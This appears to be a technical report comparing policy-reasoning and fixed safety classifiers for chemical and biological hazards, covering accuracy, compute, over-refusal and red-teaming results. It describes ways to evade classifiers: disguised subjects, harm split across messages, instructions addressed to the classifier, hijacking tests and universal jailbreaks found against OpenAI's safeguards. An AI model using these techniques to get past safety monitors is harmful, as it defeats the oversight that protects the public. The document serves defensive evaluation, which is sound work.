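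Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025, but the older design refused only 0.073% in the newer comparison. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the single exchange classifier or the cascade without a probe. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for this or for how often the full system refuses chemists and biologists, who could face many more refusals than one in 2,000.

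In GPT-5.6, OpenAI's activation classifiers pause an answer only when they detect signs of harm, and the safety reasoner then checks it. Most users never wait, as with asynchronous review, and nobody receives more text during a check, as with blocking. A scientist whose harmless answer triggers a false alarm would notice only a pause, provided the reasoner judges the answer correctly. OpenAI doesn't report how long these pauses last or how much computing is saved. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI credits the new classifiers with making its safeguards more robust against cyber abuse, which suggests that saving time and computing wasn't the main reason for adding them.

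OpenAI has to train and tune a separate activation classifier for each chatbot, because activation patterns differ between models. The classifiers produce only a score, so a reviewer gets no explanation unless a reasoning model examines the case afterwards. A developer also needs access to the chatbot's internals to use one, which rules out most companies that rent a model from someone else.

Cheaper classifiers may not reduce total spending on oversight, since companies can use the savings to monitor more. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began checking for signs of misbehavior by the model itself whenever it was used with tools, at what the company calls "significant compute cost". This monitoring is separate from OpenAI's checks on chemical and biological requests.

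### Reasoning briefly, or without words

A classifier that receives a written policy can skip the reasoning. Hoover and colleagues trained DynaGuard to answer with or without reasoning by including reasoning traces in a third of its training examples. For each item, the developer's software starts the model's output with a marker that triggers either reasoning or an immediate answer. The 8B version's average F1 across seven tests was 79.7% with reasoning and 78.4% without it.

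The developer can still ask for an explanation after the verdict. If the classifier flags 1% of messages and explains only those, the explanations add little to the total computing. But these explanations, like gpt-oss-safeguard's rationale field, can't have influenced the verdict.

*LPG* found a bigger problem with quick verdicts. It took conversations that broke one rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, which changed the correct answer to "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict 64% of the time without reasoning and 82% with it, while DynaGuard-8B did so only 36% of the time. Shuffling the order of the rules also cut DynaGuard-8B's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points but barely changed Qwen3-4B-Thinking's. A fast classifier may therefore do well on ordinary tests while relying partly on its own standard of harm rather than the written policy. With a hazard policy, it might keep blocking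 vetted scientists after the developer has removed the rule that restricted them.

*LPG*'s own classifier, Latent Policy Guardrail, is meant to keep the benefits of reasoning without the delay. A reasoning model normally turns its internal state into a word, then reads that word back in. LPG-4B feeds the internal state back in directly. It takes four such steps to work out what the user wants and six to identify the relevant rules, then writes a short verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3".

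LPG-4B learned these steps from a "teacher" model that wrote its reasoning out in full. Training pushed LPG-4B's internal states towards the teacher's, especially at the point where the teacher began its verdict. Without that part of the training, accuracy on one benchmark fell by nearly 20 percentage points. LPG-4B also had to learn to reconstruct a summary of the teacher's reasoning from its internal steps, although it doesn't write that summary in normal use.

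Results on a harder version of DynaBench, with shuffled and deleted rules, separate the effect of the internal steps from the effect of the training data:

| Version | Accuracy | Time per item |
|---|---|---|
| No internal steps | 68.1% | not reported |
| 10 internal steps | 72.2% | 871 ms |
| More internal steps | 73.5% | 1,344 ms |
| Written reasoning | 73.1% | about 4,200 ms |

Ten internal steps gave most of the benefit of written reasoning in about a fifth of the time. Na found that written traces rarely change a classifier's verdict. Extra computation before the verdict seems to help when the classifier has to apply unfamiliar rules, but that computation may not need to be in words.

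The overall accuracy of 84.5% in the earlier table overstates LPG-4B's performance, because the model trained on material from both benchmarks. It scored 96.9% on one and only 72.2% on the other. It hadn't trained on PolicyGuardBench, which tests rules for web agents, and its F1 there was 77.9%, barely above DynaGuard-4B's 77.0%. None of the tests has reported results for chemical or biological rules.

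The main drawback is that a reviewer can see which rule LPG-4B applied but not how it interpreted the message. If it cites a rule against growing dangerous organisms, the reviewer can't tell whether it got the organism, the technique or the rule wrong. A developer could have a slower model write out its reasoning for flagged or disputed cases. That would give a useful second opinion, but it wouldn't explain LPG-4B's verdict because the reasoning would come from a different model.

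## How well do they withstand adversarial phrasing?

Careful wording can fool both kinds of classifier, and no public test appears to show which is harder to fool. OpenAI has published much about attacks on its own systems, but most of those tests measured a chatbot or a whole set of safeguards rather than a classifier alone. They still help show where a policy-reasoning classifier is likely to be strong or weak.

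### How wording can mislead a classifier

A message may disguise its subject. If most of the violating examples used to train a fixed classifier named a hazardous substance, a question that leaves out the name may get a low score. Developers can add disguised examples, as Anthropic did by translating and paraphrasing texts, but they have to anticipate the disguise or something close to it. A policy-reasoning classifier could in principle work out what the text describes, such as a substance identified only by its properties, before applying a rule.

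To withstand adversarial phrasing, a classifier needs some of a chemist's knowledge, and gpt-oss-safeguard seemed to lack the biological equivalent in LatchBio's small test. Reasoning can even help the attacker, because the classifier can use a plausible cover story to argue that the text is allowed.

An attacker can also spread harmful content over many messages that each look harmless. Suppose a fixed classifier scores ten messages separately, each at 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, all ten pass, even if the answers to them combine into a procedure that the policy prohibits. A policy-reasoning classifier that receives the whole conversation can write down what the combined answers describe and judge that against the policy. A fixed classifier can read the whole conversation too, but it would need training examples of harm that builds up gradually, which are harder to write than single questions.

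Rereading the whole conversation after each message takes a lot of computing. For 40 messages of 200 tokens each, it means processing 164,000 tokens, about 20 times the 8,000 needed to read each message once, unless the software stores and reuses earlier results. Neither kind of classifier can connect messages from separate conversations unless the software supplies both conversations.

A policy-reasoning classifier is particularly exposed to text addressed to the classifier itself. It receives both the policy and the text as words, and it was trained to follow written instructions. If the text includes what looks like an instruction about the verdict, the model has to judge that instruction as content rather than follow it. A fixed classifier that returns only a score is less exposed. Odd wording can still lower the score, but there is no written rule for the text to contradict. The difference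 is one of degree, since Anthropic's 2025 input classifier also had a brief instruction in its prompt.

People with chemistry questions rarely include instructions to a moderation system, so text that contains them is a useful warning sign. A hazard policy could require the classifier to ignore such instructions and return "review" when it finds any. But that rule works only if the model follows the policy rather than the instructions in the text.

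### How well gpt-oss-safeguard keeps to its instructions

OpenAI tested whether the gpt-oss-safeguard models follow a higher-ranked instruction when a user message conflicts with it. In the hijacking test, the system message prohibits the phrase "access granted" unless the user meets a secret condition, and the user tries to make the model write it anyway. In other tests, the model must never write a certain phrase, or must keep a password or the system message secret. A score of 1 means the model always followed the higher-ranked instruction.

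| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting hijacking | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.639 | 0.512 |
| Withholding a phrase, rule in system message | 0.912 | 0.807 | 0.793 | 0.642 |
| Withholding a phrase, rule in developer message | 0.909 | 0.789 | 0.661 | 0.439 |
| Protecting a password in the system message | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.930 |
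| Protecting a password in the developer message | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.946 | 0.921 |
| Keeping the system message secret | 0.832 | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.867 |

(For the phrase and password tests, OpenAI labels the last column "120b" a second time, but the figures are almost certainly for the 20b model.)

Both safeguard models were easier to hijack than the gpt-oss models they came from, and the smaller one failed almost half the time. It did even worse at withholding a phrase when the rule was in the developer message. This is a good reason for users of the smaller model to put the policy in the system message, as ROOST and OpenAI advise.

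The safeguard models were much better at protecting secret information. The larger one hardly ever revealed its system message, which is reassuring for a developer whose hazard policy contains sensitive details. The biggest drops came in tests where the user tries to make the model write particular words. An attacker would want something similar from a classifier, since its verdict is a few particular words. OpenAI says more research is needed to explain the drops. It doesn't report how many cases each test contained, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

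These results are indirect evidence about classification, because OpenAI ran the models as chatbots, a use it recommends against. In normal use, the policy identifies the user message as material to label, which may make the model less likely to follow instructions in the message. The scores are a good reason for developers to test for hijacking under their own policies, but they don't measure how often a hazard classifier would fail.

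The jailbreak scores are even less direct evidence of how well the classifiers withstand adversarial phrasing. OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into prohibited requests and measured how often the model avoided an unsafe answer. Across four kinds of harm, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored between 0.982 and 0.993, equal to or slightly above gpt-oss-120b. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored between 0.916 and 0.963, up to 4.4 percentage points below gpt-oss-20b. None of the four categories was chemical or biological weapons, and a model that avoids unsafe answers can still label harmful text "allowed".

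Training may fix the hijacking problem. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts to override higher-ranked instructions in a newer set of tests. But Astra is a chatbot, and OpenAI doesn't say whether its classifiers received the same training. The score also depends on the attacker. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, tested Astra with attacks hidden in material that an agent reads while it works. Given 15 attempts per scenario, those attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time.

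### Attacks on OpenAI's biological safeguards

Red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, gives more direct evidence. OpenAI's biological safeguards include a reasoning monitor, so attacks on them test a policy-reasoning classifier along with the chatbot's refusals and the fast classifier. OpenAI gives no separate results for chemistry.

OpenAI recruited 16 testers with relevant doctorates to test ChatGPT agent, and they made 179 submissions. The testers considered 110 of these unsafe and sent the other 69 for a second look, including 25 in which the chatbot seemed too cautious. Sixteen submissions (9%) exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and all were resolved before release. The 9% isn't a success rate for attacks, because testers chose what to submit and OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts they abandoned.

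The UK government's AI Security Institute searched for universal jailbreaks with far more help than a real attacker would have. It could read OpenAI's policy text and the monitor's reasoning traces. Over four rounds of attack and repair, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. Reading a policy-reasoning classifier's traces probably helps an attacker more than seeing a fixed classifier's scores would, because a trace can show why the classifier misjudged a text.

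OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how this work continued until the release of GPT-5. CAISI is UK AISI's American counterpart. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described faulty product settings that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation, which had nothing to do with how a classifier reads text. By the end, according to OpenAI, getting past the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many flags. UK AISI could continue despite the flags because OpenAI had switched off account bans for the tests.

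GPT-5 used the same monitoring models as ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI reports results from several groups of testers:

| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 specialists with doctorates in biological fields | About 380 hours | 46 possible jailbreaks, 3 with specific, actionable information |
| Participants on Gray Swan's platform | 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, or 0.98% |
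| FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation | 80 hours | One possible way past the monitoring, with much worse answers |
| UK AISI | Not reported | One jailbreak that got past every layer |

OpenAI says its monitor would have blocked the three actionable answers. OpenAI also checked 60 of the Gray Swan attacks and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two weren't really violations. But it seems to have worked this out after the testing, so the testers couldn't revise those attacks to get past the monitor. UK AISI, which had inside information about the monitor, did find a way past it, and OpenAI was still patching this when it published the results.

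### Results for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

OpenAI developed four scenarios involving novel threats for GPT-5.6, which led to six new tasks for red-teamers. The safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that red-teamers used while attempting these tasks. OpenAI calls this an early result and keeps the scenarios secret, so outsiders can't judge how hard the prompts were or whether any concerned chemistry.

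At that recall, about one prompt in 15 gets through. If every attempt were independent, a person who needed ten prohibited answers would make about 154 attempts and set off about 144 flags, giving the company plenty of chances to notice. Attempts that use a universal jailbreak are not independent, because wording that works on one question is likely to work on the next.

OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It scored them on cybersecurity tasks, so the results don't measure protection in chemistry or biology. The best attack succeeded on 10% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. Other attacks may still succeed easily, since UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own testing, often within hours, and expects to find more. The monitor has the same basic design for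 cybersecurity as for chemistry and biology, but the system's recall was lower on OpenAI's cybersecurity set (80.6%) than on its biology set.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. In SecureBio's biology test, the share of dangerous requests that got through was about half as large for Astra as for Sol, though Astra also refused more benign ones. SecureBio used a fixed set of prompts, so the test doesn't measure what happens when an attacker adapts. The improvement may also come from the chatbots rather than the classifiers. When OpenAI tested the chatbots' own responses to the most severe biology requests, the share of safe responses rose from 94.3% for Sol to 99.8% for Astra.

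OpenAI retested old jailbreaks against Astra's biological and cybersecurity safeguards and found no material regressions. Its automated searches found new jailbreaks, but the ones it describes gave help with attacking software rather than with biology. Four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Outside testers of GPT-5.6 could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought, but for Astra OpenAI mentions only feedback on blocking decisions. Astra's testers may therefore have found no qualifying jailbreak partly because they had less access.

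### How defenders respond

Companies use several layers so that an attacker has to beat more than one, but how much this helps depends on how the layers are arranged. Suppose a disguised request gets past each of two classifiers 10% of the time, independently. If either classifier can block the request on its own, it gets through 1% of the time. In a cascade, the second classifier checks only what a fast first classifier flags, so fooling either one is enough and the request gets through 19% of the time.

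Running a fixed classifier alongside a policy-reasoning one, and letting either block content, might help against text that contains instructions to the classifier. There is no particular reason to expect an instruction that changes the policy-reasoning classifier's decision to also lower the fixed classifier's score, though this would need testing.

OpenAI has automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, to catch harm spread over many messages. It had earlier judged the risk of gradual leaks from ChatGPT agent to be low, based on a study of people whose scientific training was outside biology. They took hour-long quizzes on two dangerous biological agents. With ChatGPT agent, they averaged 50.5% on one quiz, compared with 44.7% without it, and 36.9% on the other, compared with 37.8%. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, so it could have missed a smaller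 one. An hour is also far shorter than the weeks or months OpenAI expects a real attempt to take, so the study is weak evidence about gradual questioning.

Account enforcement is meant to stop people who keep trying. OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic through its normal process, and every active tester was queued for human review and lost their account. Someone who asks less often or uses several accounts would be harder to catch. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each end user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole company.

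Attackers can download gpt-oss-safeguard or HaloGuard and privately test as many wordings as they like, so account bans can't stop them from practising. Reasoning from a written policy helps here if the operator keeps the hazard policy secret, because attackers then have to guess the rules. HaloGuard's decision boundary is in its weights, so a private copy gives the same scores as the deployed one unless the operator has trained it further.

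When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI's repair team may reproduce it, confirm that the system missed it, patch the automated checks, update the policy and tests, and decide whether to retrain the model. A policy-reasoning classifier should speed up the repair if the problem is a gap in the rules. Rewording the policy may not help if the model misunderstood a disguised request or obeyed instructions in the text it was supposed to judge. Some of UK AISI's findings led OpenAI to train its classifiers further. The operator of a fixed classifier can also respond immediately by lowering the blocking threshold, but this will block more legitimate questions until a retrained version is ready.

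### What a fair comparison would need

The published results don't show which of the two designs withstands adversarial phrasing better, because the tests differed. In Anthropic's bug bounty, participants attacked an overcautious prototype for cash rewards. OpenAI's testers attacked other chatbots, with different policies, time limits and scoring rules. Even for GPT-5 alone, the results range from success on fewer than 1% of attempts to a jailbreak that got past every layer of safeguards.

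The number of attempts makes a big difference. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the classifier, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and more than a 99% chance in 500. A short test could therefore make a classifier look more robust than a long test would.

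A fair test would use one hazard policy covering both chemistry and biology. The policy-reasoning classifier would receive the policy itself, and the fixed classifier would train on examples labelled under it. Both would start from the same base model and see the same parts of each conversation. Testers would score the classifiers' verdicts separately from the chatbot's refusals, which could hide the classifiers' mistakes. They should also run a version in which both classifiers use the same amount of computing per message, because a fixed classifier could be much larger than the policy-reasoning one without using more.

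For a fair comparison, both classifiers should wrongly flag the same share of legitimate questions from chemists and biologists, because a classifier can resist almost any attack by blocking nearly everything. gpt-oss-safeguard has no numerical score to adjust, so the organisers could measure its false positive rate and then set the fixed classifier's threshold to match.

The organisers would randomly assign testers of similar skill to each classifier, with the same hours, attempts and rewards. In the main test, testers would learn only whether a text passed. A separate test could show them the reasoning traces and scores, to measure how much this information helps. Testers would need to develop new attacks for each classifier, because reusing attacks written for one would favour the other. Either neither developer would repair its classifier during the test, or both would get the same amount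 of time to do so.

Specialists would then judge which texts violated the policy, without knowing which classifier had passed them. Results should be reported separately for disguised subjects, content spread over many messages, and text addressed to the classifier. A policy-reasoning classifier might do better on disguised subjects and worse on text addressed to it, and an average would hide both differences. The analysis should also compare testers, not just attempts, because one person who finds a universal jailbreak can produce hundreds of successes in an afternoon.
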